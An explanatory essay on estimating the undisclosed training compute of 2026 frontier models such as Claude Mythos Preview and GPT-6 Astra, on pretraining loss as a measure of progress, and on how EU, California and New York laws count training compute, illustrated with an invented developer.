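Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments on *My picture of the present in AI* that 10^27 seemed reasonable and that the true figure could be somewhat higher. He reasoned that each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025 and could have used 300 megawatts of it for one run.

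| | Greenblatt's revised estimate | Nesov's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 170,000 Trainium 2 | 300,000 Trainium 2, or 200,000 H100 |
| Combined peak speed, 8-bit (FLOP per second) | 2.2×10^20 | 4×10^20 |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% |
| Duration | 3 months | 3 months |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5×10^26 | 1.3×10^27 |

Most of the gap comes from the number of chips, and neither man had direct evidence of how many Anthropic used. If Greenblatt had assumed half of Rainier instead of a third, and 40% utilization instead of 30%, his estimate would have been back at 10^27.

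Nesov also checked whether a model could be large enough to make good use of that much compute. For any amount of compute, there is a best balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. He put it at about 120 training tokens per active parameter for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token. The formula for counting operations then becomes:

compute = 6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters) = 720 × (active parameters)^2

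A run of 10^27 FLOP would need 1.2 trillion active parameters and about 140 trillion tokens. Nesov thought Anthropic had designed Mythos for Google's newest AI chips, which have enough memory to serve a model with perhaps 10 trillion total parameters. If an eighth of them were active, the model would have close to 1.2 trillion active parameters, which is consistent with a run of 10^27 FLOP.

This check is weaker than it looks because it depends on the assumed number of active parameters. Nesov guessed that Anthropic had settled for about 800 billion to make the model cheaper to run. The right amount of compute for that size would be 4.6×10^26 FLOP by his own formula, which is nearly Greenblatt's revised figure. Another commenter questioned the ratio of one active parameter in eight, since most large open models use about one in 20 and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, uses about one in 30. Nesov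 replied that Chinese developers use so few because they are short of compute. At one in 20, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 500 billion active parameters, and training it on 140 trillion tokens would take only 4.2×10^26 FLOP.

The price of Mythos Preview doesn't help much either. A commenter on *Claude Mythos #3* calculated that a model with 1 trillion active parameters would use about $0.65 of chip time to read a million tokens, which might justify a price of $2.60. Anthropic was charging $25. By the same calculation, that price would imply about 10 trillion active parameters, a figure the commenter rejected. The price of Mythos 5, which is at least as capable, would imply 4 trillion.

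### How far off the estimates could be

Both estimates assume 8-bit arithmetic. If Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic, its chips would have run at about half the speed, and the estimates would fall to about 2.6×10^26 and 6×10^26 FLOP. The estimates also depend on when training began. Anthropic had a usable version by February 24, after at least some post-training, so a three-month pretraining run probably began in the autumn of 2025, when Rainier may not have been complete.

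Both estimates could also be too low, because they cover one three-month run and don't separately allow for RL. If RL took as many chip-hours as pretraining but ran at a quarter of the utilization, it would add 25% to the pretraining compute. Anthropic also uses Google's and Nvidia's chips, so Rainier's capacity isn't a firm upper limit. But using all of Rainier for three months at 40% utilization would yield 2×10^27 FLOP, and Anthropic also needed chips for customers and experiments.

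A range of 2.5×10^26 to 2×10^27 FLOP therefore seems reasonable. The true figure could be as low as half Greenblatt's revised estimate or as high as four times it. Nesov's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because it requires 60% of Rainier or an equally large cluster elsewhere. Grok 4, at 5×10^26 FLOP, falls inside the range, so Mythos Preview may have set a record by a wide margin, roughly matched Grok 4 or fallen short of it.

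### Four dates for one model

| Possible date | For Mythos Preview | What an outsider can observe at the time |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Undisclosed | Usually nothing, apart from leaks and signs of activity at data centers |
| First internal use | February 24, 2026 | Nothing, unless the company discloses it later |
| Announcement | April 7, 2026 | The name, the developer's test scores and any system card |
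| General release | June 9, 2026, if Fable 5 counts | Price, speed, and results on tests that anyone can run |

**The end of training** is the natural date for measuring compute, because the developer has performed all the operations by then. It is also the hardest date to define. Anthropic saved versions of Mythos Preview at various points in training and gave staff an early one in February. Pretraining had finished by then, but further training was still adding to the total compute.

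The date of first internal use is better than the release date for studying what a company can do, because a model can help with the company's research from that day. Outsiders learned that date six weeks late, and only because Anthropic chose to publish it. In February, when internal use began, Anthropic's Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of its models, discussed nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

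The announcement is the first date outsiders can verify, but it gave analysts no new figures for estimating compute. Greenblatt had published his first estimate before the announcement, using only what he knew about Anthropic's chips.

General release, which came 15 weeks after first internal use, lets outsiders run their own tests, although test scores can't be used to estimate compute for reasoning models. The release date is also hard to apply to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never put that model on general sale. Fable 5's release date can be used instead only if the two models share a base.

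External testers often get access to a model before the public does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 before its release, and government organizations tested Mythos Preview. These testers learn what a model can do, but not necessarily how much compute was used to train it.

### Restricted release and the databases

Paying customers used Mythos Preview, but only those Anthropic had selected and only for one purpose, so it was neither released nor unreleased in the usual sense. Meta, by contrast, announced Llama 4 Behemoth without giving outsiders access. The distinction between released and unreleased models became harder to draw in June, when the same parameters went to the public under one name and to selected partners under another.

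A ranking can treat restricted models the same way as Behemoth, giving each run one entry and noting separately who could use each model and when. A ranking that counted only models on general sale would permanently exclude Mythos Preview or, if Fable 5 shares its base, date its run to June.

Even a rule that includes restricted models will count them late. Epoch AI goes by public dates, so the earliest it could date Mythos Preview is April 7, six weeks after staff began to use it and probably some months after Anthropic had done most of the training computation.

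The model could also be missing from the trend altogether, since including it requires a compute figure, and estimates as uncertain as Greenblatt's and Nesov's are a weak basis for one. Epoch AI has projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If developers disclose less, Epoch AI will be able to count fewer models than it projected, even if companies train as many as it expects.

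Companies are most secretive about their newest and largest models, so the missing entries are concentrated at the top of the ranking. This makes them matter more than if they were a random sample.

### A jump or a return to trend

If Mythos Preview had been far more capable than the trend predicted, that might point to an unusually large training run. Anthropic looked for a change in the pace of progress by fitting two straight lines to its models' index scores over time, one before a breakpoint and one after it. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of the three preceding models was the breakpoint. The wide range shows how much the result depends on a single new model, which few benchmarks were hard enough to measure precisely.

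Greenblatt read scores of about 152.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161.0 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. In a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that the gap was worth about six months of earlier progress, or eight if gains that benchmarks miss are included. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Counting to the first internal use of Mythos Preview instead shortens that interval to 19 days, but staff had presumably used Opus 4.6 before its release too, so a fair comparison needs the same kind of date for both models.

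Results in cybersecurity are mixed. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build working attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?*, a Substack post that used only public data, put it on the cybersecurity trend or a few weeks ahead, and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A tie with GPT-5.5 doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was on trend, since both models could have been ahead. The post put Mythos Preview a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

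Part of the disagreement comes from which models Mythos Preview is compared with. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, he found that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend across all developers, so Anthropic may have been catching up.

Results from later models suggest that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump above the earlier trend. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above that trend as Mythos Preview had been, so progress had not sped up further. METR called Mythos 5 "roughly on-trend", based on a small set of difficult tasks.

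A larger pretraining run would produce this pattern, and before the announcement Greenblatt expected larger or better pretraining to account for much of the improvement. Anthropic credited human research, which is compatible with that explanation, and said it couldn't publish the details. Neither compute estimate implies an exceptional run, because training compute growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 would have reached about 1.4×10^27 FLOP by February 2026. The evidence is consistent with a jump for Anthropic and a return to trend for the industry.

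### Whether Mythos taught the later Opus models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 between April and June. Both scored below Mythos Preview and fell on the old trend line. Some people online have speculated that Anthropic distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview to write training data from February onward. It also takes distillation seriously enough to have built a safeguard against customers distilling Fable 5.

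Anthropic's tests of AI research skills offer some indirect evidence. On the five tasks with comparable results in the two system cards, Opus 4.7 closed between 38% and 87% of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For instance, Opus 4.6 sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 31, Opus 4.7 by a factor of 51 and Mythos Preview by a factor of 61. But Opus 4.8 reached only 33, and ordinary progress between versions could explain Opus 4.7's gains.

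The index scores are the main evidence against a strong teaching effect, because one might expect a much better teacher to lift Opus above its old trend. Supporters reply that Opus might otherwise have fallen below the trend. That is possible, but by that reasoning no result would count against the idea. Anthropic hasn't said whether Mythos Preview taught either model.

As with Claude 3.5 Opus and Sonnet, the answer would hardly change the ranking unless the student's total included the teacher's own training.

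### What the companies hold back now

Anthropic has continued to release its strongest models in pairs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes them as two configurations of one model, and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic product page, covers the next version. As long as the public and the selected partners get the same parameters, the restricted version doesn't come from a larger training run.

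Models that a company hasn't announced are harder to account for. In early April, Greenblatt guessed that the best internal models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person almost two hours, compared with a little over one hour for the best public models. Sometimes a developer reveals a model while still training it. That spring, Elon Musk said xAI was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, but a total parameter count isn't enough to work out training compute.

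In December 2026, the leading companies again have stronger models than the ones they sell. Outsiders can't place these models in the ranking without knowing their training compute. If other companies wait about as long as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the models they use internally are typically between six weeks and three and a half months ahead of what the public can see or buy.

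## GPT-6 Astra: estimating an undisclosed run from its hardware and its loss

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It hasn't disclosed the training compute, but it gave a rough count of the chips. Under ordinary assumptions about speed and duration, that count implies about 10^27 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The actual amount could also be half or double this estimate. In November, OpenAI published how well each of its base models predicts text. These figures show that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but outsiders can't convert them into FLOP.

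### What OpenAI and Nvidia said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the newsletter Stratechery that no OpenAI run before GPT-6 Astra had used more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports his remark along with one from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who described the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72" and mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the run its largest ever and said the chips were at its Stargate site in Texas.

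Huang's figure of 100,000 could refer to Blackwell chips or to NVLink72 racks, which hold 72 of them each. PC Gamer reported it as GPUs in its headline and as racks in its text. A hundred thousand racks would hold 7.2 million chips, with about ten times the computing power of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, so Huang must have meant chips. A hundred thousand chips would fill about 1,400 racks and make up around 15% of that fleet, a believable share for one run.

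### The figure in the New York Times

On October 15, the New York Times published an interactive article about the arithmetic that data centers perform. In his newsletter, the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026, *AI*) reported that the Times put OpenAI's GPT-1, from 2018, at 18 quintillion calculations and Astra at "nearly an octillion" (an octillion is 10^27). Parekh also described the increase as fifty-million-fold, which would put Astra at about 9×10^26.

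Parekh wrote that the Times based its numbers on Epoch AI's estimates. He didn't say whether Epoch had estimated Astra itself or the Times had extended an Epoch series. He also didn't say whether the figure includes RL, but if it came from Epoch, it probably does, since Epoch counts post-training.

At 9×10^26 FLOP, Astra would be the largest run with a published estimate, 80% above Grok 4. But that estimate presumably relies on the same public chip count as the calculation below, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

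### Working from the chips

A Blackwell chip has a peak speed of about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times that of an H100. At 35% utilization, 100,000 of them perform:

100,000 × (2.5×10^15) × 0.35 = 8.75×10^19 FLOP per second

That is 7.6×10^24 FLOP a day. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 130 days, and one of 9×10^26 would take about 120.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the precision, the utilization or the length of the run. The table below varies all three, assuming 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed. Amounts are in 10^26 FLOP.

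| Arithmetic and utilization | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days | 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 25% | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| 16-bit, 35% | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| 16-bit, 45% | 5.8 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 14.6 |
| 8-bit, 25% | 6.5 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| 8-bit, 35% | 9.1 | 13.6 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| 8-bit, 45% | 11.7 | 17.5 | 23.3 | 29.2 |

The highest value is nine times the lowest. Several different runs also give the same total. For example, at 35% utilization, 120 days in 16-bit arithmetic and 60 days in 8-bit arithmetic both come to 9.1×10^26 FLOP. We can therefore infer little about how OpenAI trained the model from agreement with the Times' figure.

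Duration is the easiest of the three to narrow down. Outside estimates of how long the largest runs last are usually three or four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. On March 12, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world at its site in Abilene, Texas. On August 1, OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra with a set of new mathematical results. If Altman was talking about Astra, the 142 days between the two statements would allow 1.1×10^27 FLOP at the speed worked out above. But he could have meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, and some of those days must have gone to post-training, which uses chips less efficiently.

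A run of 90 to 120 days gives 4.9×10^26 to 2.3×10^27 FLOP. The top of that range is less likely than the middle, because a run in 8-bit arithmetic usually achieves a smaller fraction of its higher peak speed. But the chip count, "more than 100,000", has no upper limit, and every extra 10,000 chips would add a tenth to the total. Astra was probably a larger run than Grok 4, though a slow, short run in 16-bit arithmetic would have been about the same size as Grok 4's. Astra can't be ranked against Claude Mythos Preview, whose plausible range of 2.5×10^26 to 2×10^27 FLOP overlaps most of Astra's.

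### Which stage the chip count describes

The table assumes that all the chips did pretraining or equally efficient work, but Brockman spoke only of a "run". On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment but doesn't give each one's share of the compute.

Suppose that RL runs at 10% utilization and that everything uses 16-bit arithmetic. Three readings of the chip count then give these totals, again in units of 10^26 FLOP:

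| Reading | Pretraining | RL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days of pretraining, with little RL | 9.1 | Near 0 | 9.1 |
| 120 days of pretraining, then as many chip-hours of RL | 9.1 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| 60 days of pretraining and 60 days of RL | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

The choice of reading changes the total by a factor of two, about as much as the choice of precision does. The chip count seems most likely to refer to pretraining, which needs many chips in constant communication, so the number at one site is an achievement worth mentioning. Much of the work in RL is generating attempts, which a developer can spread over separate clusters without such close links. If the count refers to pretraining, OpenAI may have used substantial additional compute for RL on chips that Brockman didn't include.

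Two other remarks add to the uncertainty. Brockman said that much of Astra's compute went into "safety and alignment". Training a model to behave well is post-training and belongs in the total, but testing whether it behaves well is part of development compute. OpenAI also told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. If those models scored Astra's attempts, their compute is part of the RL compute. If they watched the run for faults, they were doing work that engineers used to do, and few people would count their compute.

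### How two forecasts turned out

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because it expected the savings from RL to run out. That forecast was almost certainly right. Even if OpenAI's phrase "largest-ever training run" refers only to the number of chips, at 35% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic those chips would pass Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5, 2.1×10^26 FLOP, in 28 days, and the highest hardware estimate, 5.6×10^26 FLOP, in 74 days.

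Astra's estimated compute is too close to 10^27 FLOP to tell whether Josh You was right to forecast that no pretraining run would reach that size until 2027. If the Times' figure includes RL, Astra's pretraining fell short of 10^27 and is consistent with his forecast. If the figure covers pretraining alone, Astra fell short by a tenth, which is well within the error of the estimate. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic for three months or more, he was probably wrong.

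### Measuring how well a model predicts

Pretraining loss is another way to follow the progress of pretraining. To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model hasn't trained on and records the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the rest: take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, then average the results. In symbols, for N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

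loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Its chief scientist published the results on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. overfeed.news lists some of the values in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column of the table converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

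| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

These steps look small for such large differences in ability because the loss is an average over all tokens, including many that any model can guess, such as closing brackets. Difficult tokens make up a small part of that average.

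OpenAI's data cover 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. With so few models after the break, the ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten for the ratio.

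### Why a lower loss doesn't reveal the compute

If a developer keeps its data, model design and training method fixed, loss usually falls with compute along a smooth curve:

loss = floor + a / compute^b

The floor is the part of the text that no model could predict. The developer can find the floor, a and b from small runs and use them to plan a large one. An outsider who sees only the loss would need all three values to estimate the size of the run from it, and these values change whenever the developer improves its methods.

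OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 and its GPT-4.5 about 0.876. Epoch AI estimated their training compute at 3.8×10^25 and 2.1×10^26 FLOP, so loss fell by 0.028 as compute rose 5.5-fold, or by about 0.038 for every tenfold increase. At that rate, getting from GPT-4.5's loss to 0.76 through compute alone would take about 2.5×10^29 FLOP, which would have taken OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 more than ten years. A run of 9×10^26 FLOP would account for only about a fifth of the drop.

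The slope is uncertain because it is based on only two models, and both compute figures are rough. GPT-4.5's pretraining may also have gone worse than it should have. But even if the true slope were twice as steep, a run of that size would account for less than half of the improvement. Most of the rest probably came from better data and methods.

gw thinks that the February break is no mystery. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and GPT-5.5 then combined two years of accumulated research, as Brockman described it. The company also had far more chips than it had been using for pretraining, so it could follow GPT-5.5 with several larger runs in quick succession. In this account, more compute and better methods arrived together, and the chart can't separate them. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much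 of the improvement was due to compute.

The break could also be partly an artifact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects something similar, though Mowshowitz doubts it, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small. The mix of training data also affects the loss. Because OpenAI tests on code, adding more code to the training data should lower the loss even if total compute stays the same.

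The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also affect the comparison. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. If it splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more code on average, so an equally skilled model will have a higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it didn't, the chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, though the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 should be unaffected.

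### What the measure leaves out

OpenAI's chart shows the loss of the base model before any RL, so a company could use another 10^27 FLOP on RL without changing that figure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. He also published Anthropic's own loss curve.

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

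| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, even though their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its loss either, according to OpenAI. This may be why the capability indexes kept by Epoch AI and METR show no break in early 2026. In a December 5 research note, summarized by Techkoll, METR staff suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Under their hypothesis, overall ability could have risen steadily if that skill grew quickly while loss was flat and more slowly once loss began to fall.

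Loss does have an advantage over compute as a measure of ability. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who pointed out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A FLOP count misses these gains, while loss reflects those made in pretraining.

### Whether GPT-6.2 has a new base

Loss may be more useful for telling which models share a pretraining run. Epoch AI couldn't tell which base model OpenAI had used for o1 and o3. Their losses are within 0.002 of GPT-4o's, which suggests that all three came from the same pretraining run, perhaps with a little more pretraining for o3. But two separate runs could end at the same loss by chance. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have about the same loss, and nobody thinks OpenAI built one on the other.

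Mowshowitz read the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which would fit the view that OpenAI kept reusing an old base through 2025. He saw improvement starting with GPT-5.3, which doesn't quite fit The Next Web's description of GPT-5.5 as the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have continued training the old base on new data for GPT-5.3, which could lower the loss without a new run.

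The same ambiguity affects GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI was selling by November 18. The chart has a point for it, so OpenAI measured its base model's loss, but this doesn't show that the base differs from GPT-6 Astra's. gw estimated that five to six months passed between the pretraining of GPT-5.5 and that of GPT-6.2, enough for one new run of three or four months. But GPT-6 Astra falls within the same interval, so the two Astra models could have shared that run.

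OpenAI could have trained GPT-6.2 in a separate full-scale run, but the schedule would have been tight. Only 76 days passed between the announcement of GPT-6 Astra and November 18, so OpenAI would have had to start the new run before it announced Astra. It had enough chips to do so. Until there is better evidence, a ranking of runs should give the two models one entry. A ranking of named models would list both, and GPT-6.2 would rank higher if OpenAI had only added RL to Astra.

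### Loss as a limit

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Applying such limits would not require knowing how many FLOP a run took, but they raise other problems.

Every company tests on its own code, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are on different scales, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) emphasized. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared. According to Techkoll, METR thought that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026 than before, though less clearly than OpenAI's. OpenAI's change may stand out more partly because its curve had been flatter beforehand. A common test set would help, but companies would have to keep it out of their training data and agree on how to correct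 for differences between their tokenizers.

Besides criticizing the omission of RL, Kaplan objected that a developer can shift the number by changing how it organizes training or formats the test. He also objected that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more of their effort into RL, which he thought might be more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He compared open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, that had equally good base models. Their capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the leading open models (95% range 35 to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure that it would, especially since a cap would give companies a new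 reason to look for gains elsewhere.

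## What European and American laws count as training compute

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that depend on how much compute went into a model. Companies have to know whether these laws apply to them, so each law needs a rule for counting reinforcement learning, synthetic data, teacher models and unreleased models, and the rules differ between laws.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, as did Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report on models trained with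 more compute than that but, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

### An invented developer

The differences are easiest to see with one example. Northfield, an invented company with billions in revenue, trains a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4×10^26 FLOP. Nobody outside the company ever uses it. Northfield then makes a student with 50 billion active parameters:

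- It pretrains the student on 20 trillion tokens (6×10^24 FLOP).
- The teacher writes 1 trillion tokens for the student (2×10^24), of which Northfield keeps a quarter.
- The teacher also scores 500 billion tokens of existing text to provide soft targets (1×10^24).
- In RL, the student writes 5 trillion tokens and learns from all of them (2×10^24).
- Another RL run goes wrong, and Northfield throws the result away (1×10^24).

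Northfield releases only the student.

### The European Commission's guidelines

The EU AI Act gives little detail about what counts as training compute. Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out how to count training compute. They don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. As a general rule, a company counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This clearly includes RL, because any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts.

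Compute used to generate synthetic data also counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. Northfield therefore counts the compute for all of the trillion tokens its teacher model generated. A company that merges several models or starts from existing parameters also counts the compute used to train them.

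The Commission excludes from training compute testing, failed experiments that only informed the staff, and the training of reward models, which score attempts in RL. It also excludes the training of a "parent" model used in distillation. An earlier draft had counted the parent's training, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) approved of this.

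The guidelines don't mention soft targets. The teacher's scoring contributes to the student's abilities and isn't on the list of exclusions, so it probably counts. Counting it brings Northfield's student to 1.1×10^25 FLOP, 10% above the threshold.

A company may use any estimation method it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. An honest estimate of 8.5×10^24 FLOP for this student would fall within that margin, and Northfield would not have to notify the Commission. Northfield could also bring the total down to 9×10^24 FLOP by publishing all the text the teacher generated. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

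The Commission's guidelines don't settle how to count the compute for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was trained partly on predictions reused from Behemoth's pretraining. The Commission excludes compute that trains a parent model but probably includes compute that produces training signals for a student, and the operations behind those predictions did both. Before post-training is added, Maverick's total is above 10^25 FLOP if those operations are counted and below it if they aren't. Either way, Meta has until August 2027 to comply for Maverick, because it released the model before the duties took effect.

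Northfield's teacher seems to fall outside the Act, even though its training compute was 24 times the threshold. The Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If Northfield had planned to sell the teacher, it would have had to estimate the compute before pretraining and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass the threshold.

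The compute total also depends on what counts as a separate model. The Commission treats everything a company does after a large pretraining run as part of one model's lifecycle. By that rule, GPT-5 would be a late stage of GPT-4o if OpenAI reused the same base. Northfield's student had its own large pretraining run, so it is presumably a separate model. If Northfield had cut parameters out of the teacher and retrained the rest, the two might count as one model, and releasing the student could add the teacher's training compute to the total.

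The EU also has a narrower definition of training compute, which counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. It applies to a lower threshold, used to decide which models are general-purpose. A model that generates language, images or video normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, up from the 10^22 the Commission had proposed, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed the July 2025 text in May 2026.

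### The Joint Research Centre's method

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published an outside study of the same problem, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The study proposes counting computation in doubtful cases if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero is a test case for this rule. The program used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Because the games depended on how well the program played at the time, the compute used to generate them counts, and the total is about 540 times the compute used for learning alone. Epoch AI's current figure apparently doesn't follow this rule. The compute a language model uses to write its attempts during reinforcement learning counts for the same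 reason.

Erben and colleagues argue that ordinary synthetic data shouldn't count, because another developer could train a different model on it, as they could on text written by people. They add that auditors would struggle to identify synthetic text in a data set, and that a company generating its own data shouldn't face a higher count than one that buys it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to include, and the Commission followed the recital.

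The study counts the compute a teacher model uses for scoring, but not the compute used to train the teacher. It also counts distillation on soft targets, which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to a text, although these fit its test awkwardly. The teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student, so Northfield could store them and reuse them for the next student.

Erben and colleagues also want companies to estimate compute both from the hardware and from the number of operations. For 23 models where both were possible, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The main text recommends taking the geometric mean of the two, but the annex recommends the harmonic mean, which would typically be about 1% lower. Because estimates are this rough, a company could leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator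 asked about them.

By this method, the training compute of Northfield's student model is 9×10^24 FLOP, or 8×10^24 if the company excludes the scoring as minor. Both figures are below the EU's threshold. The study recommends raising that threshold to 10^26 because the current one covers many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

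Of the two versions of New York's RAISE Act, the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute had cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made from them by "knowledge distillation" if the compute cost more than $5 million, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. At 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, pretraining alone would cost about $8 million for Northfield's student, so the student would have been a frontier model under that version.

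An amendment signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the whole text of New York's RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment dropped both the cost condition and the distillation clause. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its definition of a frontier model follows California's.

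The old clause defined distillation as a supervised technique that produces a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A company could have argued that the clause did not apply because its student was noticeably weaker than the teacher, or because the teacher had only judged attempts in reinforcement learning.

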